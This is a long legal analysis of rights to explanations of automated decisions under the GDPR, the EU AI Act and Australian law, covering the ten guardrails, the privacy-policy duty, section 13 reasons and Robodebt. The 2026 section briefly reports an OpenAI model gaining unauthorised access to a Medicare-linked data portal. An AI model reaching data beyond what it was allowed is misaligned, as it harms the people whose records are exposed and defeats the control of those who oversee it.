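The *Dun & Bradstreet* standard should still influence the information companies provide without being asked under Article 13, because Article 13 uses the same phrase and the Court reads the two articles together. But a notice a driver receives at sign-up cannot explain a suspension two years later.

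### How the two rights fit together

The GDPR and the AI Act give overlapping rights that differ in several ways:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller, including a credit agency if lenders draw strongly on its score | The deployer |
| Which decisions | Those based solely on automated processing | Those based on the output of most Annex III systems, even if a person makes the final choice |
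| Must the system use personal data? | Yes | No |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| In force | Since 2018 | Probably from 2 December 2027 |

The difference over personal data is probably less important. A housing authority might use a system that scores districts rather than people, but once it applies a district's score to an applicant, the score arguably becomes information about her. The difference over human involvement matters much more, because many banks and employers have someone sign off on what the software recommends.

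The words "to the extent" in Article 86(3) suggest that, even when the GDPR applies, Article 86 still covers what the GDPR leaves out. For example, if a credit agency's score largely decides a loan application, the GDPR requires the agency to explain the score. Article 86 could still require the bank to explain how it used the score and why it refused the loan.

A bank that refuses applicants automatically must meet the Court's standard, but if an officer genuinely reviews each file, the bank may owe only the explanation in Article 86, which may be less detailed. Until Article 86 applies, neither it nor Article 15(1)(h) would entitle an applicant refused after such a review to reasons, although she could still get her data and score through the ordinary right of access. She could argue that the words "at least in those cases" extend Article 15(1)(h) to partly automated decisions, but the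 Court has not decided that point.

Borrowers may also be able to use the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026. It lets them ask for an explanation when a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, even if the refusal is not solely automated. The directive does not give rejected job applicants an equivalent right.

### Does Article 86 have to meet the Court's standard?

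On BEUC's broad reading of Article 86 it does, while on Demková's narrower one a deployer could say much less.

The judgment supports both sides. The Court relied heavily on purpose, and recital 171 gives Article 86 a very similar one. But the Court also relied on the phrase "logic involved", the GDPR's rules about clear communication and the right to contest a decision. Article 86 contains none of these, although it requires explanations to be "clear".

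Some of the standard should transfer easily. An explanation that misdescribes what happened can hardly be "meaningful" under either law, and one that the applicant cannot follow is not "clear". It is less certain that a deployer must describe the model's internal procedure and principles.

The disagreement matters mainly when an officer weighed the score against other facts. In those cases, a shorter account may be enough unless the applicant suspects that the score itself was discriminatory. If the score practically decides the outcome, the SCHUFA ruling probably brings the case under the GDPR, and the Court's standard applies anyway.

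### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 and access requests in the data part of its Digital Omnibus package. These changes are separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations can start only after that, so the current rules still apply.

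The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission's text no longer framed Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council's presidency restored that structure in April, according to its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But it kept one clarification that helps companies, which is that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), added that companies should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions.

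That clarification would make it easier for a bank to justify fully automated refusals without weakening the explanation it owes applicants. If more banks stopped involving loan officers, more applicants could demand an explanation that meets the Court's standard.

The changes to access requests could do more harm to applicants. Companies can already refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wanted to treat requests made for purposes "other than the protection of their data" as abusive, which might include requests from applicants gathering evidence for a discrimination claim. Liberties, a civil liberties group, warns that the proposal would make it harder for people to get their data from companies.

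Under the Council's June draft, the company would have to show abusive intent, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. But the draft's examples also include requests meant to adversely affect court proceedings, and a bank already in a dispute with an applicant might try to rely on that. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the position agreed in October would still make requests easier to refuse, but notes that the Council's announcement does not specify by how much. A single request to explain a refused loan should be hard to portray as abusive under any of these versions.

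## Australia's ten guardrails and what became of them

In September 2024, a month after the EU's AI Act came into force, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the government's proposals for high-risk AI in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The department drew on the EU Act and a Canadian bill, partly so that companies selling in several countries would face similar rules. In January, the government had concluded that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm.

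The paper's terms differ slightly from the EU's. A "developer" designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models, like the supplier of our credit model. A "deployer" supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, like the bank. An "end user" is anyone who uses the product, interacts with it or is affected by it. The term covers both the loan officer and the refused applicant, who need quite different information.

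### Which systems would count as high-risk

The EU lists high-risk uses in Annex III, but the department proposed principles. An organisation would have to consider the risk of:

- (a) harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations
- (b) harm to physical or mental health or safety
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
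- (d) harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) harm to Australia's economy, society, environment or rule of law

Principle (f) is the severity and extent of all these harms.

The kitchen loan would probably count as high-risk under (c), because the department lists access to finance as an example, whether the lender is public or private. Software that decides from a CV whether someone suits a job would also be high-risk. Rostering software could be, for instance if it ignored workers' caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be.

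Under principle (f), an organisation could consider how well it already controls a risk when judging its severity. A bank could therefore argue that its careful loan officers make its credit model low-risk, and so avoid the guardrail that requires careful oversight. That argument would fail in the EU under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because a use listed as high-risk stays listed even if a person signs off on the decision.

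The department asked whether people would prefer a list of high-risk uses to principles. Principles can cover new uses without an amendment and leave out harmless ones, while a list gives companies more certainty. A list would also help the applicant, because she could easily check whether credit scoring was on it, but not how her bank had weighed six principles.

### General-purpose models

The principles work only if somebody can foresee how people will use a system. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can serve many purposes, including some their developers never considered. The department therefore proposed applying the guardrails to all of them. The EU sets basic duties for all such models and adds more for those that pose "systemic risk". The department also asked whether it should instead select models using a technical threshold, such as computing power, or advice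 from a scientific panel.

Extending the guardrails to every general-purpose model would have brought in the developers least able to provide interpretable outputs, since the department itself notes that the most advanced models have limited explainability. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a submission to the consultation, argued more generally that a single set of guardrails for all models and companies would regulate too much, too little or both.

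### The ten guardrails

In shortened form, developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process
2. manage risks
3. protect their systems and govern the quality and origin of data
4. test models and monitor systems in use
5. enable meaningful human oversight
6. tell end users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content
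7. let affected people challenge the use or outcomes of AI
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance
10. carry out conformity assessments

Guardrails 5 to 10 bear on explanation:

| Guardrail | What people would receive | Who would receive it | Must it include why the model gave an output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Oversight tools from the developer, and training from the deployer | The overseer, such as a loan officer | Not expressly |
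| 6 | Notice that AI makes or informs a decision, that they are dealing with AI, or that AI made the content | End users | No |
| 7 | Enough information about the system's use or outcomes to make a challenge effective | People the system affects negatively | Arguably |
| 8 | From developers, guidance on using the system and interpreting outputs; from deployers, reports of incidents and failures | Deployers and developers respectively | Not expressly |
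| 9 | Technical documentation and records of use | Authorities on request, and conformity assessors | No |
| 10 | Certification of compliance, which the organisation can publicise | The public | No |

#### Human control

Guardrail 5 resembles Article 14 of the EU Act but seems to require more of the overseer. Article 14 requires the loan officer to be able to interpret a score correctly, while guardrail 5 also requires the officer to understand the model well enough "to accurately assess the accuracy of algorithmic advice". The officer would need some way to tell whether a particular applicant's score of 540 was wrong, and knowing how many borrowers with that score default would not be enough. This is a good argument for giving officers reasons for individual scores.

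The standard is also demanding, because explanations have rarely helped people catch a model's errors in experiments. The department's account of guardrail 5 does not mention automation bias, one of the main obstacles to meeting the standard.

The department accepted that a person cannot always intervene in real time, and that trying to may make a system less reliable. In such cases, developers should design the system so that someone can review its outputs later and reverse a decision. A reviewer would find this much easier with a record of what drove the output, but guardrail 5 does not require one.

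#### Notice and challenge

Under guardrail 6, the bank would have to notify people when AI makes or "informs" a decision, so it could not avoid the duty by having an officer sign the refusal letter. The notice would cover how the bank uses AI, but not why the applicant was refused the loan.

The department also limits this duty to systems that affect people's health, safety and human rights. A refused loan may involve none of these unless there is discrimination, even though the credit model would be high-risk because of its legal or similar effects. This looks more like loose drafting than a deliberate exclusion, since the notice is meant to let people seek redress.

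Guardrail 7 comes closest to a right to an explanation. Deployers would have to set up an internal complaints process, make someone responsible for human intervention, and give people enough information to make a challenge "meaningful and effective". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice tied the right to contest a decision to knowing the reasons for it. That reasoning would support reading guardrail 7 as a duty to give reasons.

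A bank could disagree, because the wording refers to information about the system's "use or outcomes" and does not mention reasons or the model's logic. The summary table at the end of the paper lists only internal channels for concerns and complaints under guardrail 7. The department also did not specify how detailed the information should be or how soon the bank must provide it.

Guardrail 7 would go further than Article 86 of the EU Act in one respect, because Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only as regulated products. If an AI device missed a patient's tumour, the patient could use guardrail 7, because the device would be high-risk under principle (b). But the patient might lose that protection if Parliament left medical devices to existing law, an option the department considered.

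#### Information for the bank

Guardrail 8 would require developers to ensure that deployers "can understand and interpret outputs". Taken literally, this makes developers responsible for whether deployers can understand the outputs, so a thorough manual that no loan officer could follow would not be enough. Under the summary table's weaker wording, developers would only have to help deployers interpret the system appropriately.

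The supplier would have to describe the system's characteristics, training data sources, main design decisions, capabilities, limitations and risks. This information describes the model as a whole, so it would not explain individual scores from a complex model. The supplier could also ask for protection of its trade secrets.

The bank might therefore have to give the applicant reasons under guardrail 7 that its supplier did not have to provide under guardrail 8. Articles 13 and 86 of the EU Act leave a similar gap.

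#### Records and assessment

The department cites the EU's article on logging in support of guardrail 9, but the records it lists look more like the EU's technical file. They cover the system's design, tests, data, limitations, oversight measures and risk management. The list does not mention the inputs and model version behind an individual decision. Deployers would have to keep records "relevant to the system's deployment and use", which might include those details.

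Under guardrail 10, organisations would have to assess a system before putting it on the market and repeat the assessment periodically. They would also need a new assessment if a deployer retrained the system or a change significantly affected compliance. The developer, a third party or a public body could carry out the assessment.

The paper contains no test of whether loan officers understand the supplier's guidance. Technical standards might eventually have included one, because the department was considering giving standards a formal role in showing compliance, as the EU does.

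### What the department admits about opaque models

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists "opacity or lack of explainability" among the features that make AI different from other software and justify special rules. It says that the training data for the most advanced models is often too vast and complex for people to process efficiently, that developers may not have documented it, and that researchers have not studied the techniques enough. As a result, people cannot always trace how a system reached a decision.

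The department says limited explainability creates difficulties for the people an AI system affects, the organisations that oversee it and the authorities that enforce the law. It also causes problems in administrative law, where officials may need to document a decision clearly. Under guardrail 8, the department adds that limited explainability worsens the problems that arise when one company lacks information about another's system.

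The proposals paper's main remedy is transparency. Its glossary defines transparency but has no entry for explainability or interpretability. The guardrails would have dealt with secrecy much better than with complexity, because a supplier cannot share reasons it does not know.

None of the ten guardrails expressly requires developers to justify using an opaque model where a simple one performs almost as well, though the department could have included such a requirement.

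### Three ways to legislate

The department put forward three options for making the guardrails law:

- **Option 1:** amend existing laws one sector at a time.
- **Option 2:** pass a framework law with common definitions and guardrails, which would take effect only where other laws adopted them.
- **Option 3:** pass an AI Act that applies across the economy, with an independent regulator.

The first option would have disturbed existing law the least, but regulators might have adopted the guardrails in different ways or given them low priority. A framework law would have made the definitions consistent while leaving enforcement to existing regulators, with their existing powers. An AI Act would have given the most even coverage, but it might have overlapped with other laws, and setting up a regulator would have taken time and money. To limit the overlap, the department suggested letting sector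 laws take precedence where they already met or exceeded the Act's standard.

The choice of option mattered for explanation because a bank depends on its supplier to help explain an AI system. According to the department, many existing laws bind the businesses that use AI but not those that develop it, and this gap could remain under the first two options. A bank might then have to give applicants information under guardrail 7 while its supplier had no duty to help under guardrail 8. Only an AI Act would reliably have covered both the bank and its supplier.

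### The voluntary version

The government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in the same month as the proposals paper. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* says the standard's ten guardrails are for all organisations, whether or not their AI is high-risk. The first nine closely match the proposed mandatory ones, so they call for much the same information and are equally vague about reasons for individual outputs.

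The two versions differ on the tenth guardrail, where the mandatory one requires a conformity assessment and the voluntary one asks organisations to keep consulting the people their AI affects about their needs and circumstances. Consultation may be more useful for explanations, because a bank that showed its refusal letters to a few dozen applicants would soon find out whether they understood the letters, which it might never learn from a certificate.

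The first edition of the standard concentrates on deployers, because they make up most of the Australian businesses that use AI and they had asked for help. It includes advice on buying AI, so that deployers can use contracts to hold their suppliers to the guardrails. This advice is probably the standard's strongest feature, because the guardrails are voluntary and cannot be enforced without a contract. A bank, for example, can enforce a contract in which the supplier promises to provide the main reasons for each score.

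On 21 October 2025, the government replaced the standard with the Guidance for AI Adoption, which reduces the ten guardrails to six "essential practices". It comes with resources such as editable policy templates, and the National AI Centre, which advises businesses on using AI, simplified its material so that even the smallest organisations could use it. The change probably made the advice easier to follow. Companies had also been able to use the old standard to see what future legislation might look like, but the government abandoned its plans for that legislation six weeks after replacing the standard.

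### How the plan fell away

The public had four weeks to comment on the proposals, until 4 October 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* records more than 300 submissions.

Some respondents wanted stronger legislation. The Human Technology Institute (2024), part of the University of Technology Sydney, called for a clear objective and enforcement provisions in the legislation itself. Its suggestions included a new cause of action, which would let people sue. This would have addressed a weakness of guardrail 7, since the paper does not settle what an applicant could do if the bank's complaints process did not help her.

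Industry respondents argued that mandatory guardrails could hold back productivity and innovation, according to *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Dogan Kosterit, 2026). The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, took a similar view. In August 2025 it recommended that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort", according to *Australia's AI policy vacuum* (Barrett, 2025).

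By then, Ed Husic, the minister who had launched the proposals, had left the industry portfolio. Startup Daily (2025) reported that his successor, Tim Ayres, told a technology summit the government would take its time over AI regulation. It also described Labor MPs as split on the issue.

#### The National AI Plan

The government settled the matter for now on 2 December 2025 with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). The plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe* relies mainly on existing law to deal with AI risks and leaves each regulator responsible for its own field. A new AI Safety Institute would test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. The chapter does not mention the guardrails, but it promises that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

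Accounts of the decision differ. Johnson (2025), a journalist, wrote both that the government had "dumped" the guardrails and that it was "pausing" work on them. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a law firm's briefing, concluded that there would be no standalone AI Act and the guardrails would not become mandatory. Dogan Kosterit reported that the government had decided not to proceed "at this time". The government therefore seems to have shelved the proposals without ruling them out for good.

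The Productivity Commission and the Business Council of Australia welcomed the plan. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School supported looking for gaps in existing law first, because AI has so many uses. In the same article, AI governance expert Rebecca Johnson compared relying on existing law to regulating drones with road rules.

Selvadurai's approach makes sense if somebody then fills the gaps. The government had already identified an important gap in explanation in 2024, when it wrote in its paper that people can't use their rights under existing law without the transparency to show that an AI system has harmed them. For example, an applicant may have a good discrimination claim but never learn that the model used her postcode as a stand-in for her ethnic origin.

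*Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, argues that the problems the government identified years ago remain. The plan's safety chapter does little to address them. It says the Safety Institute will help regulators uphold legal transparency standards, but it creates no new duty to tell people why a system decided against them.

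### What changed in 2026

On 1 April 2026, the government tabled its response to a Senate inquiry. In it, the Australian Government (2026) again called existing law the foundation of its approach and said that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". Online claims that the ten guardrails became mandatory in 2026 are wrong.

The response did leave open one relevant proposal, from a 2022 review of Australia's Privacy Act, to let people request meaningful information about how organisations make substantially automated decisions with their personal data. The government is considering it as part of its work on automated decisions in public services, so it is unclear whether a bank's customers would benefit.

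In November 2026, the government changed its approach to the most advanced AI after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised legislation for "frontier" AI companies and a regulator to enforce it. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly report incidents to the government.

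EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government plans six duties in all and has set no date for introducing the legislation. The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

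This plan is narrower than the one from 2024. It regulates companies by how advanced their models are, whereas the guardrails would also have covered ordinary software used for important decisions. A credit model made of several hundred decision trees is not a frontier model, so its supplier would have no duties under the new legislation. If the bank used a frontier company's model to score loans, that company would have to meet the new safety and security rules, but the rules announced so far would not help the applicant learn why she was refused.

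## Australian law that already requires disclosure or reasons

Australia has no general AI statute and the government has shelved the ten guardrails, so the explanation people can get depends mostly on who made the decision. Banks and federal agencies must both follow privacy law. Agencies must also follow administrative law, which for decades has entitled people to written reasons for many decisions.

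### The new rule for privacy policies

The newest duty is in the Privacy Act 1988, which covers federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million and some smaller ones. Parliament added the duty in 2024, with a start date of 10 December 2026. That date has not changed. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), gives it in its current guidelines, *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, and Neely (2026) warned companies about it as late as 2 December in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*.

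The duty is in clauses 1.7 to 1.9 of the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). It applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The program must use personal information about an individual, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests. The organisation's privacy policy must then state:

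- the kinds of personal information that such programs use
- the kinds of decisions that the programs make on their own
- the kinds of decisions that people make with substantial and direct help from the programs

The word "kinds" is important because a bank could probably comply by saying that its software scores loan applications using income, debts and payment history, and that staff consider the score when they decide. Every applicant would read the same statement, whether the bank approved or refused the loan.

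#### Which decisions count

The rule is much wider than the EU's definition of AI because it covers any computer program, including software that follows fixed rules. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. The rule applies if staff rely heavily on the score to decide whom to help first. A formula that only works out callers' ages from their dates of birth would not count, because it contributes too little to the decision.

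The rule still covers a credit model when a loan officer signs off on the decision, if the score is a key factor in that decision. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, it also matters whether the officer can override the model and how closely the model is built into the process. In the SCHUFA case, the European Court of Justice similarly considered whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. In Europe, that reliance can give the applicant a right to an explanation, but the Australian rule only determines what goes into the privacy policy.

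Refusing a kitchen loan seems significant enough to count, since the OAIC says restricting access to financial products clearly affects people's interests. Decisions in someone's favour count too. The same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another. In an example from the OAIC's guidelines, a rideshare company's software suspends customers' accounts, which may be a minor nuisance to most of them but not to someone who needs the service to get to medical appointments.

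The duty falls on the organisation that "arranged for" the program, which in our example is the bank. In the OAIC's view, a company that develops and hosts software for approving applications, but does not use it, is only operating the program. The supplier of the credit model therefore has no duty under this rule, not even to help the bank describe the model, so the bank has to get that information through its contract with the supplier.

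The Australian rule treats older systems more strictly than the EU's AI Act does. The OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) explains that the rule applies to all decisions made from 10 December 2026, even if the organisation set up the program years earlier.

#### Can applicants find out why they were refused?

The new rule does not entitle the applicant to an explanation of her own case. The OAIC acknowledges that the rule gives people no right to request information or contest a decision, and that organisations do not have to notify anyone. HopgoodGanim Lawyers add that the rule creates no general right to have a person review the decision, and that companies generally do not have to disclose source code or exactly how an algorithm works.

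In its issues paper, the OAIC said that disclosures should be in plain language and enable consumers to ask for more information and challenge a decision. It announced its guidance, published on 30 September, in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). But guidance cannot add a right that Parliament left out, and a person cannot contest a refusal using only a list of the kinds of data involved. The public seems to want more than such a list. The OAIC's research found that 89 per cent of Australians think they should have the right to know when automated decisions that could affect them use their personal information.

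Older parts of the Privacy Act also let the applicant ask the bank for the personal information it holds about her and have errors corrected. Her score is arguably part of that information, because the Act's definition includes opinions about a person. However, APP 12 lets a company withhold evaluative information if giving access would reveal it in connection with a "commercially sensitive decision-making process". A bank could easily claim this exception for a credit score. In the EU, the Court of Justice has ruled that a company cannot rely on trade secrets to refuse a person all information.

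The Act's credit reporting rules are more useful to her. If a lender refuses consumer credit partly because of information from a credit reporting agency, it must tell the applicant so in writing and name the agency. She can then get her credit report, see whether the phone company listed her unpaid bills as a default, and dispute the listing if it is wrong. She still would not learn how much the default lowered her score, or whether the loan would have been approved without it.

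Some people have stronger rights under an industry code or state law. The insurance industry's code of practice gives customers access to the information an insurer relied on when it handled their application, claim or complaint. In Western Australia, a law that started on 1 July 2026 requires public bodies to notify people about significant automated decisions, explain on request how the automation works, and let them ask for a person to intervene. The OAIC describes the federal rule as less onerous.

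According to Neely, an organisation can face a penalty of up to $66,000 if its privacy policy lacks required content, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. On 3 December, the regulator announced its first infringement and compliance notices under powers it gained in the 2024 reforms (OAIC, 2026). Under this rule, the bank could be penalised for leaving required content out of its policy, but not for refusing to tell the applicant why she was turned down.

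A second round of privacy reform seems unlikely to change this soon. The government released a draft bill in August 2026, and *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), from the Attorney-General's portfolio, lists its main measures. They include a "fair and reasonable" test for using personal information, stronger standards for consent and a right to have large platforms erase data, but not a right to an explanation. The consultation closed on 18 September, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* page describes the bill as still subject to further consideration.

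### Reasons for government decisions

Someone turned down by a federal agency has a much stronger right to reasons than someone turned down by a bank. Under section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, anyone who could challenge a decision in court under that Act can ask the decision-maker for a written statement of reasons. The statement must set out the findings on material questions of fact, refer to the evidence or other material behind those findings, and give the reasons for the decision. The decision-maker normally has 28 days to provide it, and a court can order a better statement if the first is inadequate.

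If the Administrative Review Tribunal can review a decision, as it can for most welfare payments, people ask for reasons under the tribunal's own Act instead. Those reasons must contain much the same information.

In *Ansett Transport Industries v Wraith* (1983), the Federal Court said that reasons should let people understand why a decision went against them and judge whether it contains an error worth challenging. In *Wingfoot v Kocak* (2013), the High Court held that a Victorian medical panel's statement of reasons had to explain the "actual path of reasoning" that led to its opinion. The explanation must therefore be faithful to how the panel reasoned, much as the European Court requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they "actually applied".

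If a federal agency refused a grant because a model gave the application a low score, a letter that reported only the score would probably fail section 13's standard. The applicant could not tell which facts counted against her or whether the agency had them right. Section 13 therefore comes closer than any other Australian rule discussed here to requiring an explanation of a model's output, although it was not written with models in mind.

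The right covers only administrative decisions made under federal legislation, and the Act excludes several classes of decision. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), the High Court held that a reviewable decision is generally final or operative, so a step on the way to a decision usually does not count. A risk score that an official considers would therefore not normally need its own statement of reasons, although the official's statement should deal with the score if it affected the decision. Outside these statutes, Australian officials have no general duty to give reasons, as the High Court confirmed in *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986).

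#### Does a computer make a "decision"?

Section 13 applies only if there is a decision to explain, and a 2018 case made it less certain that an outcome produced by a computer counts as one. A taxpayer, Pintarich, owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, including interest. In December 2014 an officer entered some details into a template, and the office's computer system generated a letter that appeared to say a payment of about $839,000 by the end of January would settle the whole debt. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed interest.

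In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter looked like an outward expression, but there was no decision to waive the interest because nobody at the tax office had considered the matter and reached that conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology because agencies increasingly make decisions without human mental input.

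An agency could use the majority's reasoning to argue that it owes no reasons for an outcome no official considered. That would be perverse, because the people whose cases received the least human attention would also have the weakest right to an explanation. But the argument may fail, because the majority was considering a letter sent by mistake, and a court could distinguish that from a program an agency deliberately uses to decide cases.

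In many areas, including social security, Parliament has avoided the problem by passing laws that treat a computer's decision as the decision of a particular official. In October 2025, the OAIC identified 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions.

These laws ensure that a decision exists but do not supply the reasons for it, so someone at the agency has to work out afterwards what the program did. If the program uses fixed rules, an official can work through them using the person's data. For a trained model, the official would need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces without changing the model. If that explanation did not match what the model did, the statement of reasons would not show how the decision was made, even if it sounded plausible.

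### What Robodebt showed

Robodebt, Australia's best-known failure of automated government, used no machine learning. Under the scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the federal government used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax data often covered a whole year. When people did not provide enough detail to establish their fortnightly income, the system spread their annual income evenly across the period and calculated a debt from the average.

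Averaging annual income across fortnights can easily produce a false debt. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. She earned $26,000 in total and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is $1,000 a fortnight, so the system calculates $13,000 of unreported earnings for the months she was on benefits.

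Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the calculation, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and the letters they received did little to explain it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in 2017 that the early letters left out important information, including the number of a dedicated helpline.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way against Deanna Amato was not valid. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

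The method divided income by 26, which is easy to explain, so the lack of an explanation had nothing to do with technical opacity. A truthful statement of reasons would have had to say something like "we assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight", and most people with irregular work would have seen the mistake immediately. Listing only the data used, such as tax records and reported income, would have hidden it. The new privacy rule requires only such a list, so it would probably not have exposed the error.

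Individual explanations would not necessarily have stopped the scheme, though, as someone also needed to examine the method as a whole. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt did not hear about the rulings.

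#### The Royal Commission and its follow-up

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services (Recommendation 17.1). It said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review, that departments' websites should explain in plain language how those decisions work, and that agencies should make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to scrutinise. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decision-making (Recommendation 17.2).

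This combination would have suited Robodebt, because experts could have found the averaging error without waiting for hundreds of thousands of people to challenge their debts individually. It would work less well for a trained model, because experts would need data and access for testing as well as the code.

The government accepted the recommendations in November 2023. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the legal framework from November 2024 to January 2025, and in May 2026 the OAIC still described the department's work as under way.

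Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require federal agencies to notify people affected by automated decisions and give them "meaningful explanations". Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating and let officials override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems, which the Ombudsman could audit. Bills from independents seldom become law without government support, so it may mainly put pressure on ministers.

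Agencies disclose little about their automation, even where they already should. Freedom of information law requires them to publish information about how they operate, including material that helps them make decisions affecting the public. The OAIC checked this information for the 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, and only four (17 per cent) disclosed in it that they were using automation. Two more were probably using automation without disclosing it there. The OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 17 were using it.

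### The federal government's AI policy

Federal agencies also have to follow the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which the Digital Transformation Agency introduced in September 2024 and revised in December 2025. It is an administrative policy, not a statute, and it does not give people a right to an explanation. Each agency the policy covers must publish a transparency statement about its use of AI. As the OAIC summarises the requirements, the statement must cover:

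- why the agency uses AI or is considering it, and in which areas
- any uses where the public deals directly with AI, or where AI significantly affects people without human review
- how the agency monitors its systems and protects the public from harm
- how it complies with the law and the policy
- when it last updated the statement

These statements are meant to give only a high-level overview. An applicant can learn from them that an agency uses AI to sort applications, but not how it sorted hers.

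The privacy regulator, for example, rewrote its own statement in October 2026 to say that it now uses AI, having previously said it did not, according to AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, a page that uses an AI model to compare versions of these statements. The regulator listed tasks such as summarising and categorising data, and promised not to use AI tools to make statutory or administrative decisions. That promise is probably the most useful part for the public, because it means they need not look for an AI system behind the regulator's decisions. The new version has a row of Xs in place of the date of the last update.

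The revised policy phases in impact assessments for certain uses of AI. A 2024 pilot version of the assessment included a question about whether a system that materially influences decisions about people would allow an appropriate explanation of the factors behind its outputs. An agency that answers this honestly before buying a model may choose a simpler one or require an explanation function in the contract. But the assessment is mainly for the agency's own use, so a person who gets no explanation cannot enforce it and would still have to rely on her right to a statement of reasons.

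### Software that works as a medical device

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates software intended to diagnose, monitor or treat disease, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans, as a medical device. Unless an exemption applies, the supplier must have the software entered in a public register before selling it in Australia, and the software must meet safety and performance requirements called the Essential Principles.

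For AI, much of the disclosure goes to the regulator. In its guidance, the TGA asks developers for evidence transparent enough for it to evaluate the product. This includes what the model is for, how they designed it, which data they used to train and test it, and whether those data suit Australian patients. A model trained on scans from one population may miss disease in another, and a doctor could not tell this from a single result.

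Clinicians and other users receive less information. The manufacturer must give them instructions that cover the device's intended purpose, safe use and relevant warnings. It must also make the software's version and build numbers accessible to them, which helps a hospital work out later which version read a particular scan. None of the principles expressly requires the software to show why it marked a scan as clear. If doctors could not use the software safely without that explanation, the manufacturer would arguably have to provide it to control the device's risks. However, a manufacturer with good test results could argue that doctors do not need it.

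Software that advises doctors is exempt from registration if it only supports a health professional's recommendation or decision, does not directly process medical images or signals from other devices, and is not intended to replace clinical judgement. A tool that suggests a treatment from a patient's notes might qualify, but the tumour program would not. Exempt software must still meet the Essential Principles, but the TGA does not assess it before sale. The doctor may then be the only person outside the company who checks the software's advice, so the model's reasons would be more useful to that doctor than to one whose software the TGA has already assessed.

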